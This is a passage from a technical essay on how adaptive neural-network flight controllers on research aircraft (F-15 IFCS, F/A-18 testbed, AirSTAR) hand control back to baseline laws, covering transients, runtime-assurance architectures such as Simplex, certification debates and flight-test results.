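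The system could also revert when the network was working properly. Bomben and colleagues list wake turbulence as one possible cause, and their pilots were flying in formation with an F-18. They moved the F-15 out to a separation of two aircraft widths, which was wider than normal, to leave room for a jolt if the system disengaged unexpectedly.

Aggressive flying caused all the safety disengagements in flight, as Bosworth notes in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*. The flights therefore tested the handover to the conventional control laws, but never with a real hardover from the research computer.

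### What happened to the network's last command

When the floating limiter's counter expired, control passed to the baseline laws, which did not include the network's correction. The system dropped the last clamped command, and Larson and colleagues mention no gradual fade.

The jolt at the moment of switching depends on how far the two sets of laws disagree about where the surfaces should be:

$$\Delta u=u_{base}-u_{res}$$

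Here $u_{res}$ is the surface command from the research laws, including the network's correction, and $u_{base}$ is the command from the baseline laws. The two commands should be close if the aircraft is healthy and the network contributes little, but they may be far apart if the network is holding a large correction, even though neither controller has failed.

### The transients on the test card

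Larson and colleagues publish one test card with measured disengagement transients. An engineering pilot flew it in the simulator at high and low dynamic pressure, with the network engaged and no failure inserted. Dynamic pressure is the pressure of the oncoming air. It rises with speed and air density, and the control surfaces are more effective when it is higher. The pilot captured set pitch angles, rolled from one bank to the other, and tightened turns to 3 g.

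| Manoeuvre | Lateral acceleration, high / low pressure (g) | Yaw rate, high / low pressure (deg/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch-angle captures | 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.7 / 0.25 |
| Bank-to-bank turns | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.3 / 0.25 |
| 3 g wind-up turns | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.35 |

The normal-acceleration transient on the card was 0.0 g in every case, and engaging the network caused no transient. The largest sideways transient was 0.08 g, well below the 0.5 g that the pilots would accept. Most of the remaining transient was in yaw, the axis on which the network's weights had kept growing during the test.

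This was an easy case because the aircraft had no failure to correct. The network was contributing little, so removing it made little difference. The card shows that reversion was smooth in a healthy aircraft, but it can't show how the aircraft would behave if it lost a correction that was holding its wings level.

In the flight tests, the pilots deliberately disengaged the system before evaluating each simulated failure. They did this in level flight, 3 g wind-up turns, half-stick rolls and 3 g roll reversals. Bomben and colleagues call all the transients benign but give no figures. These disengagements are better evidence than the card because they covered the frozen-stabilator and canard failures, though how much better depends on whether the failure was still present after the system disengaged.

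### Whether the jammed surface stayed jammed

In West Virginia University's simulation, Napolitano and colleagues defined three modes. The conventional laws flew the aircraft in nominal mode, and the experimental laws flew it in research mode and in failure mode, which also froze a control surface. The pilot could not switch directly from nominal to failure mode. When the pilot or the monitor ended failure mode, the simulation released the surface, so the conventional laws always took over an aircraft with no frozen surface.

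The simulator could also create a permanent failure, which Napolitano and colleagues called "real" to distinguish it from the removable kind. Once detected, a permanent failure raised a red flag, which signaled a return to the conventional laws. Those laws would then have had to control the aircraft with the surface still jammed. Both test scenarios that the team describes in detail used removable failures.

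The F-15 probably behaved in the same way, although the papers on it do not state outright what happened in flight. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes explain that software simulated a jam by commanding the left stabilator to a fixed position, at the trim setting or 2 or 4 degrees from it. Releasing it therefore required only a change of command. The planned evaluations also included simulated failures only under the research controller, not under the baseline laws.

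The wording of one safety restriction also suggests that reversion removed the simulated failure. Bomben and colleagues ruled out freezing the stabilator further from trim because of "excessive transients in the event of a transition to the baseline aircraft". Elsewhere in their paper, the baseline configuration means an aircraft with no failure and no adaptation. The restriction alone is not conclusive, since a reversion with the surface still frozen could also cause a large transient. Together with the way the software created the failure, it makes removal much more likely.

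Removing a simulated failure also disturbs the aircraft. With the left stabilator frozen 4 degrees from trim, the other surfaces had moved to compensate. If the baseline laws trimmed the healthy aircraft about the same way as the research laws, at reversion the left stabilator would have moved 4 degrees, the right one 3 degrees in the opposite direction, and each aileron nearly 6 degrees. A larger failure would have required larger movements, which would explain why the size of the simulated failure was limited.

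The West Virginia simulation also differed from the aircraft in what a reversion replaced. In the simulation, the conventional laws also used dynamic inversion, so a reversion mainly removed the network. The F-15's baseline laws were separate, so a reversion replaced the whole research controller. The simulation is therefore useful evidence about the switching logic, but weaker evidence about the jolt during a reversion.

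### The F/A-18 testbed

The F/A-18 that followed the F-15 had tail number 853 and later became known as the Full-scale Advanced Systems Testbed. Hanson (2009), in *Capability Description for NASA's F/A-18 TN 853 as a Testbed*, describes three states:

- **Disengaged.** The production flight control computer has complete control of the surfaces.
- **Armed.** The production computer still flies the aircraft, while the research processor starts computing its own copy of the production laws.
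- **Engaged.** The research system commands the surfaces.

The pilot armed the system from a cockpit display, engaged it with the nose-wheel steering switch, and disengaged it with one press of the autopilot disengage switch. Data passed between the production and research processors in all three states, as Miller explains in *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law*, so engineers could see what an experimental law would have done before giving it any control authority.

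The research system could also fly the aircraft with its copy of the production laws and ignore the experimental computer. Engaging it in this mode switched from one version of the production laws to another, which would let a team check the switching separately from the experiment.

The aircraft automatically reverted to its conventional control laws if it left the Class B envelope or a system failed. The envelope's fixed limits included a normal acceleration between −1.5 and 4 g, a maximum roll rate of 200 degrees per second and a maximum yaw rate of 25 degrees per second. Experimenters could set tighter limits for their own tests and change them between flights, but they could not loosen the fixed ones.

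The F/A-18's production laws were a strong fallback because they were well understood. The pilot used them for take-off, landing and the flight between test points, so reverting to them returned the pilot to a familiar aircraft. Hanson adds that the F/A-18 could recover reliably from unusual attitudes and from departures, in which an aircraft stops responding normally and may spin. Miller credits the sturdy airframe and the test system's design with letting the team take a new control law from concept to flight in a little over four months.

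All of this knowledge applied to an intact F/A-18. The simulated failures, which ranged from one jammed surface to a set of damaged-wing scenarios, were programmed into the research systems. Disengaging those systems should also have removed the failure, because it gave the production computer complete control. For this aircraft, that conclusion follows from the architecture and relies less on the wording of a restriction.

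### AirSTAR

AirSTAR (Airborne Subscale Transport Aircraft Research) used a much simpler fallback. Its test aircraft was a 5.5% scale model of a twin-engined transport, with a wingspan of 6.5 feet and a take-off weight of 54 pounds. *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, by Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky, reports flights made in September 2010.

A safety pilot took off using a hobbyist's radio transmitter, climbed, and handed the aircraft to a research pilot in a ground station. The control laws ran on the ground and sent their commands to the aircraft by radio. They had three modes:

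- **Mode 1** turned the research pilot's stick movements into surface positions, with some shaping of the stick response but no sensor feedback. This was the reversion mode.
- **Mode 2** was a conventional controller with sensor feedback and fixed gains.
- **Mode 3** held the research laws, on a separate processor from the rest of the flight software.

Mode 1 used no feedback, so it could not react to a false sensor reading or itself cause the control surfaces to oscillate. It also did not rely on an accurate model of the aircraft, which damage could have made wrong. But it did not damp the aircraft's motion, so the airframe had to be stable enough for a person to fly unaided, and the pilot had to make every correction.

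That was a demanding job because the pilot had little time to react. The team had scaled the model's weight and inertia as well as its shape, so that its motion would match that of a full-size aircraft on a shorter timescale. Under this scaling, time shrinks with the square root of length, so motion at 5.5% scale unfolds about $1/\sqrt{0.055}\approx4.3$ times as fast. A one-second delay by the pilot was therefore equivalent to a delay of more than four seconds in the full-size aircraft.

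Although Mode 1 was simple, it also needed the ground computer and the radio link. The research pilot flew using a synthetic display driven by the aircraft's sensor data, so a bad sensor could still mislead the pilot, though it could not affect the control law. The last resort was the safety pilot, who watched the aircraft directly and could take back control with a switch on the transmitter. The team kept the aircraft within about half a mile so that the safety pilot could see it.

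The F-15 was unstable without software control of its canards, so it could not have used a fallback like Mode 1. Its baseline laws needed working sensors and feedback. The earlier AFTI/F-16 programme faced the same problem on an experimental fighter with digital controls and limited natural stability. *AFTI/F-16 flight test results and lessons* describes a trade-off between simplicity and capability in any backup that differs from the main system. A simple backup is easier to verify and less likely to share the main system's faults, but an unstable aircraft needs a capable one.

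AirSTAR also handled simulated failures differently. Gregory and colleagues describe a separate failures module that could run alongside any of the three modes. Reverting to Mode 1 did not have to remove the fault, so researchers could test the fallback on an aircraft that was still impaired. Returning control to the safety pilot should have removed the fault, since the aircraft then no longer took commands from the ground computer.

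### How a handover can do harm

#### Fading out a bad command

The F/A-18 and AirSTAR both faded between control laws. On AirSTAR, the commands from the old law faded out in a straight line while those from the new one faded in at the same rate. Over a fade lasting $T$ seconds, the surfaces receive

$$u(t)=\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)u_{old}+\frac{t}{T}\,u_{new}$$

A fade prevents a jump when two healthy laws disagree. If the old law has failed, however, the fade keeps part of its false command alive. Take the F-15's pitch hardover, which the floating limiter could hold to 61 deg/s². If a one-second fade had followed, with the false command held at that level and nothing opposing it, the aircraft would have gained another

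$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times61\times1\approx31\ \text{deg/s}$$

of pitch rate. That is more than five times the 5.7 deg/s it could have gained before the limiter disengaged the network. Dropping the command at once avoids this, at the price of a sharper jolt when the correction was genuine.

The fade also has to run somewhere that the fault cannot affect. Hanson lists fading among the functions of the F/A-18's research flight control system. A later diagram in *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* (Miller, 2014) shows the output selection and fading logic in the production computer. The second arrangement is safer because disengaging a failed research processor would not depend on that processor.

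#### Mismatched integrators

An integrator adds up errors over time, so its output depends on past errors as well as the current one. After the F-15's stabilator froze, the integrators in the research laws retrimmed the aircraft, with help from the network when it was engaged. Much of the correction for the jam was therefore stored in the controller that a reversion would remove.

If the jam remains at the handover, the baseline laws have to build up the correction again while the aircraft rolls and pitches. Removing the simulated failure at the same moment avoided this, one of the hardest parts of the handover, because the baseline laws could start from their normal trim.

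An idle controller can cause problems if its integrator keeps running while another law flies the aircraft. With a steady pitch-rate error of 0.5 degrees per second, for example, the integrator accumulates 10 degrees of error in 20 seconds. The idle controller has no means of correcting that error as it builds up, but will act on all of it when it takes over. Engineers prevent this by resetting the integrator or by making the idle law follow the active one.

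Starting values caused problems when NASA used an F/A-18 to test the adaptive controller for the Space Launch System. Miller reports that repeating test points back to back exposed bugs in how the software initialised its filters, which, like integrators, store information about earlier signals. The tests also revealed a small flaw in the controller's response when it started with the aircraft already rotating. These faults appeared when the experimental law took control, but a fallback law with the same faults would have the same problems when it took over.

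#### Switching in a hard manoeuvre

When a new control law takes over, the aircraft still has the motion it had under the previous one. This is why the baseline laws could not prevent the overshoot after Pick-a-Limit disengaged the network in the simulated hardover.

Reversion is also most likely during hard manoeuvres, as the F-15's disengagements under aggressive flying showed. Its test pilots were therefore right to practise disengaging in 3 g turns and rolls as well as in level flight. *AFTI/F-16 flight test results and lessons* concludes from the earlier fighter's tests that protection against leaving the safe envelope must remain equivalent during the transition to degraded control. AirSTAR met part of this requirement with a load protection system that stayed active in every mode.

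#### Repeated switching

A handover disturbs the aircraft, and the disturbance may trip a monitor and cause another handover. Handovers can accumulate quickly. In one West Virginia simulation with demanding pilot inputs, the monitor disengaged the research laws three times before the 60-second mark. The research laws were flying again at 60 seconds, and the right stabilator froze at 70 seconds.

At 75 seconds the surfaces crossed their caution bounds. The monitor released the stabilator but left the research laws in control. Soon the surfaces crossed their failure bounds, and the monitor reverted to the conventional laws. The aircraft had gone through ten changes of control law or failure state in little more than a minute.

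Napolitano and colleagues limited this risk by letting the monitor switch only to a healthy aircraft and its conventional laws. Only the pilot could engage the research laws or start a failure, so the software could not switch back and forth by itself, though a pilot could still repeat the cycle by re-engaging the research laws.

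## Whether reversion can protect a damaged aircraft

Engineers want a learning network mainly because damage may leave the baseline control laws unable to fly the aircraft. If a monitor disengages the network after such damage, the aircraft reverts to laws that can no longer fly it. The F-15 flights did not test this case, because reversion almost certainly removed the simulated failure along with the network.

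The objection applies only to damage that the network can handle but the baseline laws cannot, which makes reversion dangerous. If the baseline laws can still fly the aircraft, reversion worsens handling somewhat but doesn't cause the loss of the aircraft. If no controller could fly it, reversion makes no difference. The F-15's frozen stabilator was probably too mild a failure to make reversion dangerous, since pilots flew with it while the network was off, though they still had the research laws' fixed error compensation.

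### Telling a faulty network from a damaged aircraft

Jacklin points out that software able to make rapid adjustments after damage can also malfunction and make a healthy aircraft unflyable. Reversion should immediately take control away from a faulty network on a healthy aircraft, but leave a sound network in control of a damaged one, even if the network's commands are large and the aircraft is flying badly.

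A false command and damage to the aircraft can produce similar readings in a monitor. West Virginia University's final design monitored the tracking error and the network's output on each axis. Both rise after a false command, because the output jumps and the aircraft departs from its reference model. They also rise when the aircraft loses part of a wing, because it rolls without any command from the pilot and the network responds with a large correction.

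The order of events might distinguish a false command from damage. After a false command, the network's output changes before the error appears, whereas after damage the error appears first. But the gap may be only a fraction of a second, and a pilot fighting a damaged aircraft may move the stick abruptly, which can itself make the output jump.

A monitor can reject correct data in an emergency. John Rushby's *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009) describes American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were recovering from a major upset on 12 May 1997. When the indicated roll rate passed 40 degrees per second, the aircraft's fault-detection system treated the reading as implausible, although it was correct, and reset a data bus. The pilots lost their instruments during the recovery. The incident involved no learning software, but a monitor on an adaptive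 controller could make the same mistake.

Whether automatic reversion is a good policy depends partly on which failure is more common. Suppose an alarm means either that the network is faulty, with probability $p$, or that the aircraft is damaged, with probability $1-p$. Reverting is safer if

$$p\,H_n>(1-p)\,H_d$$

where $H_n$ is the added risk of losing a healthy aircraft by leaving a faulty network engaged, and $H_d$ is the added risk of losing a damaged aircraft by taking a sound network away. On the F-15, $p$ was close to 1, because real damage was unlikely in a short series of research flights and the single-string computer was a known weak point. An airliner's network would presumably run on redundant hardware. Faults would be rarer, so a larger share of the alarms would come from real damage. The case for automatic reversion therefore gets weaker as the network becomes more reliable.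 (The comparison leaves out a faulty network on a damaged aircraft, for which there may be no good response.)

### Rushby's argument

Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, argues in a set of slides, *Certification for Adaptive Controls* (2011), that any certificate has to rest on some assumption about how much damage the aircraft may have suffered. Certification is conceptually an ordinary problem when the damage falls within that assumption, but for damage beyond it engineers can offer only simulations, which he considers weak assurance.

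Rushby thinks it is almost impossible to write a useful assumption about damage. It might cover the loss of any part of any one flight surface, but a part that has come off cleanly affects the aircraft differently from one that is still flapping. It might cover the failure of any one actuator, but the manufacturer would do better to build in more fault tolerance. He concludes that the certificate may as well assume an undamaged aircraft.

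In one of the two designs Rushby then considers, a conventional law flies the healthy aircraft and an adaptive law takes over after damage. He rejects both automatic and manual switchover, because he believes an automatic one is impossible to certify and pilots "would never use a manual one".

In the other design, an adaptive controller always flies the aircraft, and the certificate covers only its behaviour on an undamaged aircraft. That avoids the switch, but regulators would have to accept a learning controller in everyday flight. Rushby objects that the learning and the control might interfere with each other, and that engineers cannot verify stability against a model the software learns in flight. He thinks advanced control theory could solve both problems. His remaining objection is that the software is not a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm, and he offers no such remedy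 for it.

The difficulty with a network like the F-15's is that nobody can predict its inputs after an unknown failure. I think "deterministic" is the wrong word for what such a network lacks, because its update law would have turned identical inputs into identical weights.

Rushby proposes using the Simplex architecture, in which a certified controller takes over when an untrusted one reaches the edge of a safe envelope. He would use it to trim each aircraft more efficiently and to reduce gain scheduling. A conventional aircraft may need as many as 30 sets of gains, and its manufacturer has to certify each set and the blending between them. If the conventional controllers only had to be safe, they would need far fewer sets, and the adaptive law could provide the performance. Reversion makes sense for these uses because the aircraft is intact.

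On a damaged aircraft, the guardrail might stop the adaptive law from doing what is needed. Rushby suggests removing the guardrail in "Hail Mary" situations, but acknowledges that this brings back the switchover problem.

Rushby also doubts that damage is a good reason for adaptive control. Its supporters often cite the DC-10 at Sioux City, whose crew steered with engine thrust after losing all hydraulics, and the 737 near Pittsburgh whose rudder went hardover. He thinks the remedy in both cases is to build a better aeroplane. For upsets and unusual attitudes, he would prefer an outer control loop that can fly aerobatic manoeuvres, leaving the primary controls unchanged.

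His point about damage assumptions is the strongest part of the argument, and it weakens most of the replies. His claim about pilots is much weaker because he gives no evidence for it. The loss of X-15-3 supports it a little, since Adams apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96, but a crew whose aircraft has stopped responding has a strong reason to try a switch.

Rushby had earlier been more hopeful about automatic switchover. *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* (Rushby, 2008) proposed monitoring the assumptions in an aircraft's safety case, the structured argument that it is safe. An assumption that failed in flight would show that the conventional controller was outside the conditions its designers had planned for. The following year, Rushby suggested using such a monitor to trigger the adaptive law. He wrote that a regulator might relax its concerns about an adaptive law on a "potentially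 doomed" aircraft but would be extremely concerned about the switch.

Rushby recognised two weaknesses in this approach. Sensors cannot readily check every assumption, such as which faults may occur, and the monitor has to be almost perfect. He and the computer scientist Bev Littlewood had shown that, in a suitable architecture, a channel with a reliability of 0.999 and another with a 0.999 probability of being perfect could together reach a reliability of 0.999999. But if a monitor can trigger different behaviour, the result depends mainly on the probability that the monitor itself is perfect, presumably because a false alarm can endanger an aircraft that was flying normally.

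### What the adaptive part does

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a report for the FAA, includes an analysis by NASA's Langley Research Center. In that analysis, whether a fallback is feasible depends on what the adaptive software is used for.

Reversion is easiest to use when the learned software only estimates a number that affects performance or efficiency. Engineers set a safe range for the estimate, and a monitor replaces any estimate outside it with a conventional value, such as the midpoint. They still have to show that the resulting jump in value is safe. For example, if the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2, reverting to the midpoint moves the value by at least 0.2. A wider range gives the software more freedom but makes the jump larger.

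The risk is greater when a controller uses the estimates to calculate its gains, as in indirect adaptive control. A wrong estimate can make the controller less robust even when the estimate is within the permitted range. The jump to a fallback value may also cause an unsafe transient.

Direct adaptive control, which the F-15's second-generation network used, is the hardest case. According to the Langley analysis, it may be the only way to keep an aircraft stable after a very large change, but setting bounds on its parameters or establishing a baseline for reversion may be infeasible. Safety may then depend entirely on analytical evidence produced before the aircraft enters service.

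The F-15 could revert to its conventional control laws because the aircraft itself was undamaged and those laws already worked on it. Any similar aircraft would still have this baseline software after real damage, but the software might not be able to control the damaged aircraft.

Adaptive software that only monitors or plans is easier to handle because people can usually check its results before acting on them. They lose that chance if an alarm triggers an automatic response or the software replans in real time.

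### Fallbacks that might survive damage

Damage severe enough to defeat the normal baseline laws might not defeat every conventional controller, so a simpler fallback might still work. One such fallback, AirSTAR's Mode 1, used no sensor feedback. But it suits only a stable airframe, and damage may make the airframe unstable.

Another option is to check the fallback while the system runs instead of requiring engineers to verify it before flight. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) propose this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a similar approach in which the system can always return to the last safe trajectory it computed. Checking at run time allows more capable fallbacks, including other neural networks. However, these checks depend on predicting the aircraft's motion, and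 a prediction for an intact aircraft may be wrong for a damaged one.

#### Several fallbacks

Engineers could also give the aircraft several sets of control laws to fall back on instead of one. Barron Associates' *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a poster on work for the US Air Force, proposes multiple baseline controllers and multiple transition controllers. It also separates hardware fault detection from the monitor that checks the advanced controller for errors, which is useful because a damaged actuator and a faulty network need different responses.

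The difficulty is the same as with gain scheduling, since someone has to foresee the damage that each fallback will handle. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) makes this limit explicit by defining the coverage of a bounded system as

$$D_{RTA}=\left(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\right)\cap\left(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\right)$$

$D_{RF_i}$ is the set of operating points at which engineers have assured fallback $i$ at design time, and $D_{M_j}$ is the set at which they have assured that monitor $j$ will detect misbehaviour. Adding a fallback extends coverage only to points where a monitor also works. Damage that puts the aircraft outside $D_{RTA}$ is beyond the standard's scope.

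ASTM also requires a priority scheme for choosing among fallbacks that are operational and applicable. The software needs some diagnosis of the damage to determine which fallbacks are applicable to a damaged aircraft. The F-15's limiter would also have needed a diagnosis to choose its settings.

#### A fallback designed for a changed aircraft

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, answer the objection most directly. Lui Sha devised the original Simplex architecture, and the paper concedes that it may not work after physical damage, because its safe envelope belongs to the undamaged system. Their reply denies that the fallback has to be a law designed for a healthy aircraft. They add an unknown term to the usual model:

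$$\dot{x}=Ax+Bu+f_k(x,t)$$

The function $f_k$ represents the effect of the $k$th failure. A monitor estimates it from the difference between the motion the model predicts and the actual motion. The estimate equals the true disturbance passed through a low-pass filter, whatever commands the main controller sends. A faulty controller therefore doesn't corrupt the estimate of the damage, which solves much of the problem of telling controller faults from damage.

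The system switches to its fallback if the estimate passes a threshold or the aircraft is about to leave its safe envelope. Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft's pitching motion, with a failure that tripled the size of the disturbances. With the fallback turned off, the aircraft became unstable. Across 5,000 runs with different starting states and failure times, the monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of cases.

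The fallback keeps the aircraft within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an ideal, undamaged model. For the version that cancels the estimated disturbance, their formula can be rearranged as

$$\varepsilon=\frac{c\,(L\rho+b)}{1-cL}$$

where $L$ limits how steeply the effect of the damage grows with the aircraft's motion, $b$ limits its size when the motion is zero, $\rho$ depends on the aircraft's state at the switch, and $c$ depends on the fallback's design. The safe envelope has to leave a margin of $\varepsilon$ around its edge. Allowing for worse damage raises $L$ or $b$, which increases $\varepsilon$ and shrinks the region from which the switch is safe. If the allowance is too large, no such region remains.

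The proof needs $L$ and $b$ in advance, which are the damage assumptions that Rushby thought nobody could usefully write. It also assumes a minimum time between failures and no failures of sensors or actuators. A jammed stabilator changes $B$, the effect of the commands, so the proof does not cover the F-15's main test case.

### Relying on the adaptive law

One of the RSimplex fallbacks uses L1 adaptive control, which separates the speed of learning from the robustness of the controller. In *An L1 adaptive backup flight control law for transport aircraft*, Sun, Choe and colleagues also propose an L1 law as the backup after vertical-tail damage. These designs reverse the F-15's arrangement by making the adaptive law the backup.

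Engineers might not need a conventional fallback if they could prove an adaptive law safe. According to the Langley analysis in Wilkinson and colleagues, L1 control offers guaranteed stability and fast adaptation without the usual compromise between the two. Rushby reports that his colleague Ashish Tiwari used a computer to verify properties of an indirect adaptive controller.

These proofs also have limits. Souanef (2022) warns that faults can create so much uncertainty that even an L1 controller performs worse or becomes unstable. Wang and colleagues add that widening the filter bandwidth lets the controller cancel more of the disturbance but can reduce its stability margin. Wong, Schierman and colleagues, in *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*, write that such guarantees are often "deemed relatively weak" for safety-critical use, although they were arguing for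 monitors as an alternative.

The remaining reply is to keep the adaptation small. Rushby describes a proof in which the first half shows that the conventional part of the controller keeps the aircraft stable if the adaptation is small, and the second shows that the adaptation stays small if the conventional part works well. Because each half relies on the other, the proof has to start from a safe state and show that neither condition can fail first. A monitor could enforce the limit on adaptation, so the proof would not have to establish it.

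According to this reply, a useful network does not need the authority to make large corrections. That is plausible for improving trim on a healthy aircraft, but much less plausible for controlling a severely damaged one. The F-15's range limit, for example, would have disengaged the network even if the aircraft needed a larger correction. Rushby would again allow the monitor to be removed in an emergency. A cockpit switch would let the crew decide, but if they used it by mistake on a healthy aircraft, they would lose the protection against a hardover.

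## How bounded controllers performed in flight

A limit on a learning controller protects the aircraft but also affects what the controller learns. The F-15's network changed its weights while the tracking error was above a threshold. If a limit reduces a command, some of the error remains however large the weights become, so the update law keeps changing them.

### Learning against a limit

Suppose the network commands a pitch acceleration of 80 deg/s² and a limiter passes only 52. The aircraft falls behind its reference model, so the learning signal $Z$ stays large and the term $-GZB_a$ keeps enlarging the weights. The command rises to 90 and then 100, but the limiter still passes about 52. The damping term eventually stops the growth, but by then the weights may be far larger than the task needed. When the pilot relaxes the demand, the network still holds an oversized correction and takes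 time to unlearn it. Integrators in conventional controllers have the same fault, called wind-up.

Physical limits can cause wind-up just as deliberate ones can, because control surfaces have stops and actuators have a maximum speed. In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues describe a case from piloted simulation of an F/A-18. Their simplest adaptive controller worked very well for the kinds of change in the aircraft that it could cancel. With other kinds of change, or when the pilot moved the stick rapidly, some error remained. The controller kept adapting until the surfaces reached their maximum speed, and the aircraft became unstable.

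The F-15's floating limiter left little time for wind-up because it stopped the learning as soon as it clamped, and in pitch it disengaged the network after eight learning steps. The dead zones and weight limits inside the network had no such time limit and caused more trouble in flight.

### Freezing the weights, or slowing the model

Freezing the weights while a limit is active, as the F-15's stop-learning signal did, is simple and needs no model of the aircraft, but it also stops the network from learning things that would still be useful. This matters most on a damaged aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes note that after the F-15 had retrimmed for the larger stabilator failures, its working surfaces sat closer to their stops, so large manoeuvres such as full-stick rolls were more likely to saturate them. A rule that froze the weights at every saturation would interrupt learning during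 those manoeuvres.

Pseudo-control hedging lets learning continue. Eric Johnson and Anthony Calise described it in 2003 in work on limited-authority adaptive flight control. The pseudo-control, $\nu$, is the acceleration that the controller commands before dynamic inversion turns it into surface positions. The software estimates $\hat{\nu}$, the acceleration that the surfaces can deliver within their limits, and subtracts the shortfall from the reference model:

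$$\nu_h=\nu-\hat{\nu},\qquad \dot{x}_{ref}=f_{ref}(x_{ref},\delta_{stk})-\nu_h$$

Here $f_{ref}$ is the acceleration that the reference model would normally have for a given stick position $\delta_{stk}$.

Suppose the controller commands a roll acceleration of 100 deg/s², but the ailerons are at their stops and can produce only 70. Without hedging, the aircraft is 15 deg/s behind its reference model after half a second, and the network learns from that gap. Hedging prevents the gap by reducing the model's acceleration by the missing 30 deg/s². If damage reduces the aircraft's actual acceleration to 60 deg/s² instead of the estimated 70, the remaining 10 still appears as an error, and the network can learn from it.

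Hedging does not make the aircraft roll faster, and it requires engineers to decide what to treat as a limit. If the software treated a frozen stabilator as a limit, hedging would remove from the error the response that the network was meant to restore. With hedging, the reference model also depends partly on the aircraft's limits, so a stability proof has to cover the model and the aircraft together.

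The published accounts of the F-15 network describe dead zones, weight limits and damping, but not hedging. In *Flight Testing Advanced Control Functions on a Passenger Aircraft*, Weiser, Milz and colleagues (2024) list hedging among the features they added to a dynamic-inversion controller for a Cessna Citation. That controller did not learn, so its flights do not show how hedging affects a network.

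### The F-15 made less stable

The network helped most when engineers made the F-15 less stable. Bosworth gives a real example of a stability failure in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. A B-1A bomber crashed in 1984 after its wing sweep changed without a matching transfer of fuel, which altered its stability by more than the control system could handle.

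The F-15's canards normally moved so that the aircraft appeared neutrally stable to the rest of the control system. Engineers multiplied that movement by factors ranging from 1 (no change) to −1.75. Pilots then flew a fixed series of manoeuvres that also trained the network, including complete rolls and turns at 3 g and 4 g. Finally, they moved the stick back and forth at increasing frequency so engineers could calculate the stability margins.

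Phase margin is how much extra lag the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Gain margin, in these tests, is how far the loop's gain can fall before it becomes unstable.

| Canard multiplier | Phase margin, network off | Phase margin, network on | Gain margin, network off | Gain margin, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB |
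| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB |
| −1.75 | 12.4° | – | 0.6 dB | – |

At the −1.50 setting, an 18% fall in gain would have made the aircraft unstable with the network off, compared with 44% with it on. Pilots had not yet flown the −1.75 setting with the network when Bosworth wrote.

The phase margins make the improvement look larger than it was, because the network also made the loop faster, and a given delay causes more lag in a faster loop. Dividing each phase margin by the frequency at which it applies gives the delay the loop could tolerate. At −1.50, the tolerable delay rose from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds, although the phase margin more than doubled. At −1.00, the tolerable delay fell from 0.24 to 0.20 seconds. The network therefore protected the aircraft much better against a loss of gain than against added delay.

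The network's weights did not settle, especially at the more severe settings. When a pilot repeated the frequency sweep at the −1.50 setting without resetting the network, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit of −0.5. The aircraft matched its reference model more closely, but a resonance began to appear at about 15 radians per second. Bosworth warns that the rising gain was reducing the stability margin at high frequencies and could eventually have made the structure vibrate.

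Like a limiter, the sweep left an error that no change in the weights could remove, because the aircraft could not follow its fastest stick movements. Pilots would not normally fly such a sweep, but Bosworth notes that gusts, or abrupt manoeuvres after a failure, might have a similar effect. The update law contained no measure of stability margin, so it would have responded only once the aircraft began to oscillate. He suggests adding such a measure, and also letting the reference model adapt so that the aircraft could match it with less gain.

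Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that, in formation flight with a canard multiplier of 0.2, the aircraft followed pitch commands more closely with the network on. Pilots noticed the improvement, and one commented that the aircraft seemed "much more predictable".

### The F-15 with a jammed stabilator

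With the left stabilator frozen, the first version of the learning network gave little or no overall benefit. Two pilots flew in formation at 1 g and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1 (satisfactory without improvement), 4 to 6 are Level 2, and 7 to 9 are Level 3. Both pilots gave the aircraft without the failure a 2 for fine tracking, the part of the task in which they held a precise position.

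| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot | Fine tracking, network off | Fine tracking, network on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trim | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The failure left the network little room to improve handling. Pilot A at first found the aircraft unpredictable, but rated the same failure much better on a later flight, before trying it with the network. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes call the later ratings without the network "disappointingly benign", because they had expected the failure to degrade handling far more. Comparing the network's results only with Pilot A's first attempt would have made an improvement from practice look like an improvement from the network.

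The network improved handling in some ways. With the stabilator at −2°, Pilot A described the aircraft as less sluggish. This was consistent with the flight data, in which the frequency of the aircraft's strongest pitch response rose from about 2.1 to nearly 3 radians per second. The network also reduced the unwanted roll from pitch commands by about 30%.

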